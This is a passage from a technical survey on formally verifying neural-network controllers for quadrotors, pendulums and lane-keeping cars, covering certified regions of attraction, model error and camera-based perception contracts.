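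*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) reports that counterexample-guided training with exact verification scales to systems with six to twelve states. The upper figure doesn't indicate the size of the region, and a larger region can be much harder to prove. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* reports that no earlier method produced a region for its 12-state quadrotor. Its own controller brought the drone to the target in more than a million simulated runs, but an attack could often still find states in which $V$ failed to decrease. For a six-state quadrotor, the paper proves only that the drone can't leave a certain inner region, and the proof took 58 hours.

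Harapanahalli and colleagues certified a large region for a ten-state quadrotor in 644 seconds, including training. The region covers positions up to 10 m from the centre in each direction and tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. But they proved a different property, contraction, meaning that neighbouring runs move closer together. The proof doesn't ensure that the drone stays inside the region, and in simulation some runs left it before returning. It also sets no limit on the control commands, although real motors have limits. Their check needs $2^n$ matrix calculations for $n$ states, or 1,024 for this drone and about a million for a system with 20 states.

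Akinwande and colleagues likewise concluded in 2026 that the leading closed-loop verifiers can't yet handle the network sizes and motion models that autonomous vehicles require.

### The motion model

Each proof applies to the real system only to the extent that its equations of motion are accurate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a quadrotor controller trained with CT-BaB, but a small neural network replaces the drone's equations to make the problem easier for verifiers. As with a perception surrogate, the proof holds only for the replacement network.

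Developers can allow for some error in the model. In a second experiment, Junnarkar and colleagues let the pendulum's actual torque differ from the commanded torque by up to 25%, in any pattern. This covers a motor that is weaker or stronger than expected, but not other errors, such as a wrong pendulum length. Training enlarged the certified region from 6.0 to 8.1, and verification took 96 minutes.

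### Cautious guarantees

A certified region is usually smaller than the region in which the controller works. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), which certified a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, found signs that the controller works from more starting states than the proof covers. Confining a vehicle to its certified region would then rule out some states that its controller can handle.

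Training for a proof can also change how the vehicle drives. As with retraining on failures, the loss needs a progress term so that training doesn't produce a car that never moves. But the driving doesn't always become more cautious. In the lane example, the controller that was easier to verify corrects 70% of the offset in one step instead of 50%, which passengers might find abrupt. The comparisons above cover certified region and computing time, but not comfort or journey time.

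### Controllers that rely on a camera

None of these controllers takes images as input. The eight-state quadrotor comes closest, because its controller uses sensor measurements and an estimate of the state, and the proof includes the estimation errors. But those errors develop according to known equations, and no such equations exist for the errors of a neural network that processes camera images in fog.

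A perception contract could close this gap by specifying the errors that training must account for. Suppose the camera network's estimate of the offset in the lane example can be wrong by up to 0.2 m. The inner search then covers both the offset and the error, and the verifier's bound for offsets from 0.4 to 1.0 m becomes $(1 - 0.8k)^2 - 0.16$. The controller with $k = 0.7$ no longer passes, and $k$ has to exceed 0.75. The resulting proof would hold for the real car only while the network's error stayed within the contract's 0.2 m limit.
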